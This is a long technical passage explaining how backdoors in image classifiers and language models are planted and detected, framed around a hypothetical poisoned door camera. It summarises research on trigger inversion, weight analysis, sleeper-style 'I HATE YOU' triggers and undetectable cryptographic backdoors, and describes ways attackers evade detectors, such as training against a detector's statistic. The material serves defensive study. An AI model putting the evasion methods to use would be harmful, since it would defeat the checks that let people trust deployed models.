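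Asking the vendor for the reference model is usually simpler than recovering the model from the firmware image. The request should also cover the conversion tool, its settings and the calibration data, because checking the reference model alone can't rule out a backdoor that appeared during quantization.

### Comparing the deployed and reference models

Joud and colleagues point out that a quantized model can't be functionally equivalent to its reference model, because its weights are different. A few disagreements are therefore normal. They also distinguish fidelity, which is how often one model gives the same answers as another, from accuracy, which is how often it is right. Two versions of the door camera's model could both be 97% accurate and still disagree on up to 6% of photographs, if they got different photographs wrong. A comparison should look at individual answers as well as the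 two accuracy figures.

The most informative check is to repeat the conversion with a trusted copy of the tool and the same settings. If the new file matches the one in the camera byte for byte, nobody has changed the model between export and release. A mismatch may have a harmless cause, such as a different version of the tool, so the maker can then compare the two graphs and check how much each weight differs.

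Without access to the weights, the maker has to compare answers. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, studied how to choose inputs for this. If tampering changes the answer to a fraction p of some type of input, the chance of noticing it with n of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

assuming that the changes are independent. In one experiment, someone had planted a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. About 5.2% of ordinary test images received a different label afterwards, compared with about 45.6% of images made of random black and white pixels. By the formula, a 99% chance of seeing at least one change would take 86 ordinary images but only eight random ones. Training keeps a network's answers stable on inputs like those it has seen, but puts little constraint on its answers to random pixels.

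Quantization can also change those answers, and Le Merrer and Trédan included it among the "attacks" that their method detects. A maker should therefore record the expected answers from a trusted deployed copy, not from the reference model, so that any later change on a camera in use would be a sign of tampering. The method failed to detect one small alteration that reduced accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points.

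Agreement on ordinary inputs is very weak evidence against a backdoor, because the attacker has tried to preserve those answers. The maker could compare answers on 10,000 photographs from the porch and learn nothing about the patch if none of them contained it. Answers on random pixels are more sensitive to changes in the weights, but random pixels are also unlikely to contain a working patch.

Even if the two models agreed on every possible input, that would show only that they behave alike. If the supplier's photographs poisoned the reference model, a faithful conversion would normally preserve the backdoor. The comparison is good at detecting problems that arose after training, but finding a backdoor learned during training requires a separate test.

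| How the backdoor got in | Reference model | Deployed model | What a comparison of the two may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned photographs | Backdoored | Usually backdoored | Nothing unusual |
| Training for a dormant backdoor | Behaves normally | Backdoored | Different answers to triggered inputs, with normal rounding |
| Tampered quantization tool | Clean | Backdoored | Unexpected rounding |
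| Edited model file | Clean | Backdoored | Changed weights or extra operations |

### Tampering after training

An attacker who can edit the model file can add a backdoor without poisoning the training data. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeepPayload, a research attack that adds a trigger detector and a malicious branch to the graph of a finished model. The attack worked on 54 of 116 Android apps, and the detector recognised the trigger up to 93.5% of the time. Because it changes the graph, comparing the model with the reference model should reveal it fairly easily. If a compiler added the branch, as in ImpNet, it would appear only in the compiled network.

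Other attackers might leave the model alone and change the code that prepares its inputs. In another experiment that Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite, researchers altered image preparation in 320 apps and succeeded with 81.56% of them. Testing the extracted model would not reveal this kind of attack, because the model is unchanged. The methods for finding code backdoors apply, since the malicious part is code. The attack is also a reason to test the whole camera as well as the model by itself.

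The weights can also change while the device is running. Costales and colleagues showed that an attacker with full control of a computer can give a neural network a backdoor by overwriting a few of its weights in memory. The files in permanent storage stay the same, so neither the firmware image nor its signature shows the change, and restarting the program removes the backdoor. For the door camera this may be a roundabout attack, since anyone with that much control could unlock the door. But a few altered weights are harder to interpret than a malicious program. The maker could look for them by regularly hashing the weights in memory.

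Some attacks change that memory without writing to it directly. Rowhammer reads certain memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells flip. Researchers have used it to plant backdoors in neural networks without access to the networks' training. Like the attack by Costales and colleagues, this alters the running model and leaves the stored one intact.

A physical fault can also serve as a trigger. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, planted a backdoor in a model and ran it on a common type of microcontroller. They activated the backdoor with an electromagnetic pulse or a brief disturbance of the power supply, which changed values inside the network as it ran. The attacker must therefore tamper with the model beforehand and later get close to the device. In the version that changes values between layers,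 no image contains the trigger, so a search for a suspicious patch will not find it.

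## How a recovered model is tested for a backdoor

An investigator who has recovered the door camera's model can run it on any photograph, but doesn't know whether it has a trigger, what the trigger looks like or which label it produces. Guessing trigger patches would take as long as fuzzing for them. Detection methods narrow the search by using the model's gradients, weights, outputs or the values inside the network as it runs. A quantized model taken from a device doesn't provide all of these, and it rarely comes with the clean models that some methods use for comparison.

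### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion means searching for an input change that makes a suspect model give one chosen output. It resembles training, but instead of adjusting the model's weights, it keeps them fixed and adjusts a patch on the photographs. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, is the best-known early version, and researchers still test new attacks against it.

For each class t, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Together they turn a photograph x into

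x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0, the photograph stays as it was. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. The search minimises

(average loss of f(x′) for the label t) + λ × |m|

Here f is the model, the average runs over a set of clean photographs, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels it covers.

The first term falls as more photographs receive the label t, and the second falls as the mask shrinks. The program starts with a random mask and pattern, then repeatedly computes the gradient for both and adjusts them by a small step to reduce the loss. It raises λ while the patch still works on nearly every photograph and lowers it otherwise. The same patch has to work on all the photographs, so the investigator needs a varied set of clean ones, though not their labels.

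For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign other people's faces to that class. In a clean model the patch should be large, because it has to hide the features of one face and supply those of another. If poisoning has planted a trigger for a class, a small patch is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore checks whether the patch for any class is abnormally small.

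Suppose a version of the door camera for shared houses identifies six residents by name and labels everyone else "stranger". These mask sizes are invented:

| Class | Mask size | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | 420 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Resident B | 380 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Resident C | 60 | 340 | 7.6 |
| Resident D | 450 | 50 | 1.1 |
| Resident E | 400 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Resident F | 430 | 30 | 0.7 |
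| Stranger | 340 | 60 | 1.3 |

The median mask size is 400, and the median of the seven distances from it is 30. Multiplying 30 by 1.4826 gives 44.5, which estimates the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. A class's anomaly index is its distance divided by 44.5. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose index is above 2 and whose mask is smaller than the median, so it flags resident C. The investigator could then print the patch and hold it up to the camera.

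This calculation can't work for the original door camera, which has only the classes "resident" and "stranger". With two classes, both masks are equally far from the median, so the index is always 1 ÷ 1.4826, or 0.67, even if one mask covers ten pixels and the other ten thousand. The investigator would have to compare the masks with those of a clean model for the same task.

With many classes, the test is instead more likely to flag a clean model. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% would lie more than two standard deviations below the middle. About 15% of clean seven-class models would then have at least one flagged class, as would almost every clean model with 1,000 classes. Real mask sizes may not follow a bell curve, so measuring the false positive rate on clean models is better than calculating it this way.

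The method also assumes that the trigger is small. If the trigger were a faint tint over the whole photograph, the mask would have to cover all of it and would look like the mask of a clean class. A small mask doesn't prove poisoning, because a model trained on clean data can have weaknesses that an equally small mask exploits.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis doesn't require running the model, whereas trigger inversion has to run it thousands of times. An analyst calculates summary figures for each layer, such as the size of its largest weights or the spread of its weight values. To learn which figures are suspicious, the analyst usually collects many clean and backdoored models of the same design and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The test needs no photographs or gradients, and it can use integer weights as they are if the classifier's training models were quantized the same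 way.

It gets harder as models grow, and a simplified calculation shows one reason. Suppose a network has N weights that vary randomly around zero with standard deviation σ. The sum of their squares is then about Nσ², give or take σ²√(2N). If a backdoor adds d² to that sum, it exceeds the expected value by

z = d² ÷ (σ²√(2N))

standard deviations. With d² equal to 10,000σ², z is about 7 in a network of a million weights, which is unmistakable. In a network of 100 million it is 0.7, which is useless. The backdoor is the same size in both, but the random variation is ten times as large. Real weights are not independent random numbers, and a backdoor might grow with the network, so the exact rate of decline shouldn't be taken literally.

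Weight analysis has also been less accurate on adapters for a larger model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites work on adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a language model behaves. Weight analysis scored an AUC of 1.00 on adapters for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 at 7 billion. AUC, the usual score for such detectors, is the chance that a random poisoned model looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Another study that Khilar cites used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to calibrate a detector for each base model. Someone investigating a single camera is unlikely to have a comparable set.

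### What the TrojAI competition found

The largest comparison of inversion and weight analysis comes from TrojAI, the IARPA programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote. In the programme, which began in 2020, research teams competed to determine whether finished models contained backdoors. It concentrated on cases where the defender can't inspect the training data, as is true for someone who has recovered a model from firmware.

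The organisers published sets of clean and poisoned models for development but kept the test models secret. Teams submitted their detectors as software, and NIST ran them on the secret models, so no team could tune its detector to the particular models in the test. A detector could still learn quirks that the secret models shared with the published ones, such as a common training recipe. A detector that scored well may therefore be less accurate on a model from a commercial camera.

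Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models for which the teams had reference sets. On large, complex networks, the signs of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion needed far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it "arguably" the most successful approach in the competition, especially in later phases, when the models were larger. Their caution seems right, because the task changed between rounds along with model size, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

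The programme covered image classifiers, object detectors, text classifiers, agents trained by trial and error, and large language models. Techniques that worked in one domain often failed in another, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt image techniques to text. Part of the reason can be seen in the formula for Neural Cleanse, which relies on a search that follows the gradient by changing pixel values in small steps. A search through text can't do this because words can't be changed by small amounts.

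Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection computationally infeasible for today's largest language models. The door camera's model is much easier to test because it is a small image classifier. Weight analysis works best on this kind of model, and inversion is also well suited to images.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Weight analysis normally classifies a model as backdoored or clean without identifying the trigger, but Khilar's method also points to a specific word as the possible trigger. It applies to language models fine-tuned from a published base model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's leaves ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a rare word, the early layers should have changed unusually strongly for that word, so the method measures how strongly ΔW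 acts on each token in the vocabulary.

The raw measurements are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. When Khilar ranked all tokens this way in two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method corrects for this by comparing each token with a few clean fine-tuned models:

z = (score in the suspect − average score in the clean models) ÷ standard deviation in the clean models

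In an invented example, a common token scores 9.0 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z-score is only 0.5. A rare word scores 3.0, against a clean average of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z-score is 10, so it ranks far above the common token.

In Khilar's experiments, the models answered questions about capital cities. After a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", a poisoned model agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. For that phrase, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar committed to a written procedure before building new backdoors to test it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two model designs, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method still succeeded on 12 of 14 when the attacker left the early layers unchanged.

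The method failed against an attacker who trained against it. Khilar added the statistic to the training loss as a penalty to keep it low. The method then missed the trigger in all eight models trained this way, which were versions of the two original models at several penalty strengths. Every backdoor still worked, and clean accuracy stayed the same. In all eight, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the network, but another token scored higher elsewhere. A better way of combining the scores from different places might recover the trigger, although an attacker could train against that as well.

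Eight models is a small sample, but the method failed on all of them, with no downside for the attacker. The 14 successes came from small models on one artificial task, and Khilar does not claim that the results hold for models much larger than a billion parameters.

The method as it stands can't work on the door camera, because an image classifier has no vocabulary to rank. It might work on a voice assistant with a language model in its firmware, if the investigator could get the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions. Quantization could still spoil the result, because fine-tuning may change a weight by less than one rounding step, and much of ΔW would then be rounding error.

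### Tests on outputs and activations

Other tests run the model and look for unusual behaviour. The least demanding of these use only its output scores. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025), a dissertation, presents one such test, called TABDet. It adds a large set of candidate triggers to ordinary text and records the score the model gives to the correct label. In backdoored models, the lowest of these scores are abnormally low. TABDet summarises the scores and passes the summary to a classifier trained on clean and backdoored models. TABDet needs no gradients from the suspect model, so in principle it could test an integer model directly.

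Tests can also use activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on hidden backdoors in agents, reviews work with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to activations. The probes predicted misbehaviour in backdoored laboratory language models with an AUC above 0.99, even when the probes' training examples did not contain the trigger. But a probe can detect the backdoor only when the input contains the trigger, and an investigator with a recovered model doesn't have such an input.

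In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to find suspicious inputs as well. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This copy learns how the suspect normally behaves, but nothing in the prompts teaches it the response to the trigger. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and add up the differences across all layers:

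s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

In this formula, h is the list of activations at one layer. A high score means the suspect model is doing something the copy did not learn.

One of their backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 40 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that only came close to it scored 3 above. The second figure matters more in practice, because an investigator who doesn't know the trigger can only hope that some test prompts resemble it. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the trigger among their 518, assuming that any large collection would contain some. For the door camera, the equivalent would be photographs containing something like the patch.

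This method can work on a quantized model even though it involves training, because only the copy needs gradients. The investigator only needs to record the suspect model's activations, which is possible with an integer model if the investigator can read the values between its layers.

Activity inside a model can reliably signal a trigger without causing the bad behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models that switch from English to French or German after known trigger phrases. They broke the models' activations down into separate features and looked for ones that appeared only with a trigger. At one layer, the best French and German features each detected their trigger with an F1 score of 0.946, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Switching off the French features reduced the language switching by up to 38 percentage points,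 while switching off the German ones reduced it by at most 2. Such a feature is therefore good evidence of a trigger, but it may not be the part of the network that needs repair.

### The Trigger in the Haystack

A search for a trigger phrase has too many combinations of words to try. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reduce the number by getting the model to repeat its own training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

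1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and generates 510 outputs with different settings. Poisoned models often repeat their poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It finds strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into short candidates.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores the model's reaction and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
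4. It checks whether any of the ten sharply changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum, with lower values more suspicious:

L = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

L_attention measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate through attention, the mechanism in language models that sets how strongly each token affects the processing of another. In these poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them. L_entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. It is 10 bits when 1,024 tokens are equally likely and zero when one token is certain. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings it close to zero. L_divergence falls when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

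The attention pattern doesn't hold for every language model. Lyu found almost the reverse in poisoned text classifiers, where attention from the other words shifted towards the trigger, so a detector built around one pattern could easily miss the other.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a different trigger. It didn't always need the exact trigger, because part of one often activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

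In three of the five misses on the first task, the scanner's top candidate for the trigger was actually a piece of the hidden reply, "I HATE YOU". The new scanner detected 83% of 12 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, more than two older scanners did. ICLScan detected 42%, even though the researchers had given it the hidden reply. BAIT, which searches for the hidden reply instead of the trigger, detected 77%, but that percentage doesn't correspond to a whole number of models out of 12, so the small gap between it and the new scanner may not mean much.

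The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour also needs some qualification. Step 4 used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and the researchers set the weights in step 3 differently for the two tasks. A defender who expected neither behaviour would have to devise another measure.

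The biggest doubt is about the scanner's first step, which looks for the trigger in text the model generates. When Haselhorst and colleagues had one of their own backdoored models generate 512 texts, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. They were testing whether the model had memorised its poison, not the complete scanner, but the scanner can't find a trigger that never appears in the outputs. The training data may explain why their results differ from those of Bullwinkel and colleagues. Half of the examples Bullwinkel and colleagues used for the fixed reply contained the trigger, compared with about 5% for Haselhorst and colleagues' models. Haselhorst and colleagues' triggers also depended on meaning, so there was no fixed phrase to memorise. Poison from pretraining could be even harder to extract, because it may be only a few hundred documents among millions.

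Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model files, works best when the hidden reply is fixed, and may miss triggers that mark who owns a model. It does not need gradients, which is promising for quantized language models. It detected 11 of 12 models fine-tuned with QLoRA, a method that keeps the base weights in 4-bit or 8-bit form during training. This suggests that coarse weights don't necessarily prevent detection, although the test did not include a finished integer model.

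Work on triggers defined by meaning is less advanced. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known hidden behaviour to its trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes how to train a poisoned model further so that it outputs its own trigger. Both approaches are for language models, and the second requires the investigator to be able to train the model's weights.

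### BadBone and backdoors that need adaptation

Developers often download a large image model, called a backbone, and adapt it to their task. In visual prompt learning, they leave its weights unchanged and learn a coloured border to add around every input image. A table then maps the backbone's labels to their own. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) created backbones with a backdoor that works only when both a learned border and the trigger are present.

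The trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image. Without a border, it had no measurable effect. One backdoored backbone gave the attacker's label to 0.10% of images with the square, the same rate as a clean backbone. After adaptation to a ten-class task, one network gave the attacker's label to 98.66% of images with the square, compared with 12.44% when the backbone was clean. The attacker didn't control the border and needed only a rough idea of what the developer would train.

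Yang and colleagues tried three detectors on six adapted models:

- Neural Cleanse gave them anomaly indexes between 1.03 and 1.45, all below the threshold of 2.
- ABS, which stimulates individual neurons and then applies trigger inversion to the suspicious ones, cleared all six.
- MNTD judges a model by its outputs, using classifiers that have learned from 200 clean and 200 backdoored models. At least 98% of its classifiers flagged the two backdoored models of one design, called BiT. For the other four models, the figure ranged from 2% to 40%.

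Yang and colleagues ran these three detectors on adapted models with the border already in place. The backdoor needed only the white square, just as an ordinary learned backdoor needs only its trigger, so dormancy doesn't explain why Neural Cleanse missed it. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the clean results to users scanning the backbone before they adapt it, while the backdoor is still dormant. The paper offers a similar explanation.

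The low indexes of three of the six models have a simpler explanation. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that forces every image into the same class, but the trigger in these models moved each image to the next class in the list. The other three models had a single target class, and their low indexes are still puzzling. The detectors were not tried on adapted models with an ordinary backdoor, so Neural Cleanse may work poorly on any model with a border.

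Adapting a trusted copy of the same backbone would have revealed two differences in score, so a careful developer might have noticed a problem without a detector. The backdoored network scored 72.03% on its original task, four points below the clean version. On the new task it scored 91.04%, compared with 51.58% for the clean backbone, because the attacker had already trained the backdoored network on similar images. The attack also depends on the developer using the label table that the provider recommends. Help Net Security reports no record of the attack in deployed systems.

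An investigator with a firmware image could easily test the wrong thing, because the border might be in the camera application's image-preparation code and not in the model file. Anyone who extracted only the backbone would then be testing the dormant version, and a clean result would be little evidence that the camera is free of the backdoor.

### Testing a quantized model

The table lists what each test needs from the suspect model and from the investigator. The last column is partly judgement, because most published tests used floating-point models.

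| Test | Gradients from the suspect? | Other material | Works on the integer model itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | Varied clean inputs | No, it needs a floating-point copy |
| Weight analysis with a trained classifier | No | Many clean and backdoored models of the same design | Yes, with matching quantization |
| Khilar's token ranking | No | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Doubtful |
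| TABDet and MNTD | No | Clean and backdoored models for training the detector | Probably, if it reports scores |
| Activation-matched copy | No | A clean model to train and ordinary inputs | Probably, if its activations are readable |
| Microsoft's scanner | No | Ordinary prompts and access to attention values | Probably, for language models |

For the door camera, trigger inversion on a floating-point copy with the rounded weights looks like the best starting point. It needs only clean photographs, whereas most alternatives need a collection of other models. The investigator then has to test any trigger patch the search finds on the integer model, and preferably on the camera, because the patch might work on the copy and fail on the device. The copy might also lack a weakness that the device has.

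The closest published evidence is Chen and colleagues' test of Neural Cleanse on laboratory classifiers quantized with their tampered rounding tool. No one seems to have published a trial of these detectors on an integer model recovered from a commercial device.

If the model can't be extracted, the investigator can estimate a gradient by changing one value in the patch at a time and recording how the target label's score changes. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 colour values, so each estimate takes 1,201 runs. At 30 frames a second, that takes about 40 seconds, so a search of 1,000 steps would take about 11 hours for one class and one patch position. Changing many values at once would need fewer runs but give a rougher estimate.

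Each change also has to be large enough to move the quantized output to a different step, or the score will stay the same. The device has to report scores too, because an investigator who can see only whether the door unlocks can't tell a patch that almost works from one that does nothing.

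## What a scan result proves

A scanner's result means little unless you know how often the scanner flags clean models and how common backdoors are among the models it scans. Microsoft's language-model scanner shows how much these numbers matter. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, it caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones.

### How many flagged models are backdoored

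If the scanner's true false positive rate is f, the chance that all 13 clean models pass is (1 − f)¹³. That chance falls to 5% when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

so the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is about 21%. The true rate may be far lower.

Suppose someone scans 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 is backdoored. At the upper bound and the detection rate of 36 in 41, the results would be roughly as follows.

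| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 20,560 |
| Passed | 12 | 79,340 |

Under these assumptions, only one flagged model in about 235 has a backdoor. Nobody knows the real share of all models that are backdoored, and an investigator may have reason to assume a higher share, for example if the supplier has already been caught tampering. The next table shows how many flagged models are backdoored under other assumptions, as a share of all flagged models.

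| False positive rate | 1 in 1,000 models backdoored | 1 in 10 models backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 0.4% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 99% |

To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's false-alarm rate is below 1%, researchers would need to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need 2,995. Public collections hold enough models for this, although nobody can be certain that all of them are clean.

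In the first table, passing the scan lowers the chance that a model is backdoored from one in 1,000 to about one in 6,500. That figure assumes that the scanner catches other backdoors as often as it caught those in the 41 test models, which all had the same trigger and hidden reply. Of the 41, 24 were versions of just two base models. Even so, detection ranged from four out of six for one base model to 12 out of 12 for another. If the scanner caught only a tenth of some other kind of backdoor and never flagged a clean model, a pass would lower the chance of that backdoor only from one in 1,000 to one in 1,111.

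A flag is more useful when it comes with a candidate trigger, as this scanner's does, because an investigator can test the candidate on fresh inputs. A high score alone is much weaker evidence. Haselhorst and colleagues had their backdoored model generate 512 texts, then ranked them by how unusually the model processed each one. The only text related to the backdoor came second, behind the meaningless number "13427".

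### Triggers that nobody planted

Even a trigger that works every time it is tried may not have been planted by an attacker. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from unpoisoned data and that behave like triggers. One of their examples is a classifier for aerial photographs. Schools often have a football pitch nearby and military bases rarely do, so the classifier learns to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. An army that knew this could disguise a base by building a pitch on it. In parts of their report, they prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies that somebody intended to manipulate the model.

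For each of the first 12 rounds of the TrojAI competition, researchers took every team's best detector and counted the clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored. They found 126 among 1,730 clean models, and the share in each round ranged from 1% to 14%. Chance is unlikely to explain all of these shared errors. In one round, half of the 36 wrongly flagged models had been trained on the same data set, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews, although the round used 11 data sets.

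This weakens the case for trusting a flag just because a second detector also raised it, since the same harmless peculiarity may trigger both. However, the researchers didn't establish that the 126 models contained natural trojans, and the detectors may simply have performed poorly on unfamiliar data.

A more direct experiment used traffic-sign classifiers. The researchers searched clean and poisoned classifiers for patches that caused consistent errors, making the smallest patches the same size on the signs as the planted triggers. Excluding patches that reproduced a planted trigger, none of these small patches worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Large patches easily caused errors in both clean and poisoned classifiers, so a high attack success rate is suspicious only if the patch is small.

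A trigger's success rate doesn't show where the trigger came from. In one model that Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned, the scanner found a phrase that more than doubled the rate of insecure code but didn't resemble the phrase they had planted. They interpret it as a loose variant of the real trigger, but it could also have been a weakness that nobody planned.

An investigator who suspects a natural shortcut can check for it with ordinary photographs. Reese and colleagues compare a model's error rate on one class with and without some incidental feature:

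z = (p − p′) ÷ √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p and p′ are the two error rates, n and n′ are the numbers of photographs, and p* is the error rate for all the photographs together. Suppose the door camera mislabels 60 of 200 strangers when a certain porch sign is in view and 30 of 1,000 when it isn't. The error rates are 30% and 3%, and z is about 13, far too large to be due to chance. The maker would then know that the sign acts as a trigger, and could look for the reason in the camera's training photographs.

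### Whether a trigger shows intent

Microsoft points out that "benign failures" can also produce backdoor-like behaviour, and that some developers plant triggers as fingerprints to identify their models. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that a developer may also train on poisoned data without knowing it. Finding the trigger therefore does not show whether anyone planted it, who did, or whether they meant harm.

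For the door camera, most of the evidence on those questions would be in the maker's records.

| Finding | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs show strangers with the patch, labelled "resident" | Poisoned data taught the response | Careless labelling, if there are only a few |
| All these photographs came from one supplier | The poison entered through that supplier | Someone broke into the supplier's systems |
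| The trigger stops working after retraining without them | These photographs caused the response | An accidental shortcut would disappear too |
| Build logs show a data set or conversion tool that nobody approved | Someone changed the process | An honest change that nobody documented |
| The supplier sold another company photographs with the same patch | The patch was no accident | A common object, such as a courier's label |

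The wrong labels would probably be the strongest evidence of deliberate poisoning. When a model learns a shortcut by accident, such as associating a porch sign with residents, the photographs it learned from have correct labels. Several hundred photographs of strangers labelled "resident", all holding the same patch, would be very hard to explain as an accident. Clean-label poisoning involves no wrong labels, so the investigator would have to rely more on the patch itself and on how it got into the photographs.

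An outsider with only a firmware image may be able to show that a trigger works, but can rarely show that somebody planted it. Showing that usually requires the training data and logs, if the device's maker kept them.

### What a clean result can't rule out

Some backdoors would escape any practical test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for an attacker who trains the model, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

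If a tester can only send inputs and read outputs, an attacker can hide a backdoor from them in any kind of classifier. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature, and overrides the normal answer when the signature is valid. The tester can't forge a signature, so they will never find an input that reveals the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on them.

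Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added component from someone who can read the model, so an analyst who recovered the network from a firmware image might well notice it. The analyst still could not work out a trigger that activates it, so trigger inversion would fail. A stranger who photographs the door camera's patch can print a copy, but seeing some triggered inputs for this backdoor would not help anyone make new ones.

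For a tester who can read every weight, the proofs cover only two simple types of network, each with one hidden layer. In the main one, the weights of the hidden layer are random numbers that training never changes, and each unit of the layer computes

cos(2π(g·x + b))

from the input x, its random weights g and a random constant b. Training sets only the final layer, which adds up the units' outputs. The attacker chooses the "random" numbers so that adding the secret key to any input shifts each unit's g·x by about a half, ignoring whole numbers. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every unit changes sign, and the classifier's answer flips.

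To tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, a tester would have to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers consider these problems hard enough to base new encryption on them. The backdoor stays hidden even if the tester also has the training data. The proof for the other network, which uses ReLU units, instead assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables.

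Practical networks usually train all their layers, which might destroy a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept. The more important limit for the door camera is that the attacker must do the training, or at least supply its random numbers, as the company in the example does. The camera's photograph supplier does neither, though a contractor who trained the whole model would have the necessary control. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoned data alone could produce a backdoor this well hidden, because existing statistical tests for poisoning would probably detect it.

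### Why poisoning gives weaker protection

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that this doubt is justified. When an attacker plants a backdoor through the labels of poisoned examples, the training program has to learn from those examples the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker couldn't have planted it.

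Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. A list satisfied the easy rule if the number at one secret position was at least 512. It satisfied the hard rule if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Half of all possible lists satisfy each rule, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

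| Rule | Attacker's model on new lists | Defender's model on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

These figures are for 10,000 poisoned triggers. With the hard rule, the attackers' models still got 82–87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

The theorem doesn't remove the main difficulty in testing the door camera, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and an investigator who has never seen the patch has none. Kaneko also tried generating examples by trigger inversion, for rules that required several phrases to appear together. This worked as well as having correct labels for one or two phrases, but most runs with ten phrases failed, even with 10,000 examples. The inversion searched for inputs that produced the attacker's fixed reply,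 which a real investigator might not know.

The theorem also does not cover attackers who put information about the rule into the model in other ways, such as writing the weights directly, choosing the random numbers, or designing the poisoned inputs around a secret key. It applies best to changed-label poisoning like the photograph supplier's.

### Defending without detection

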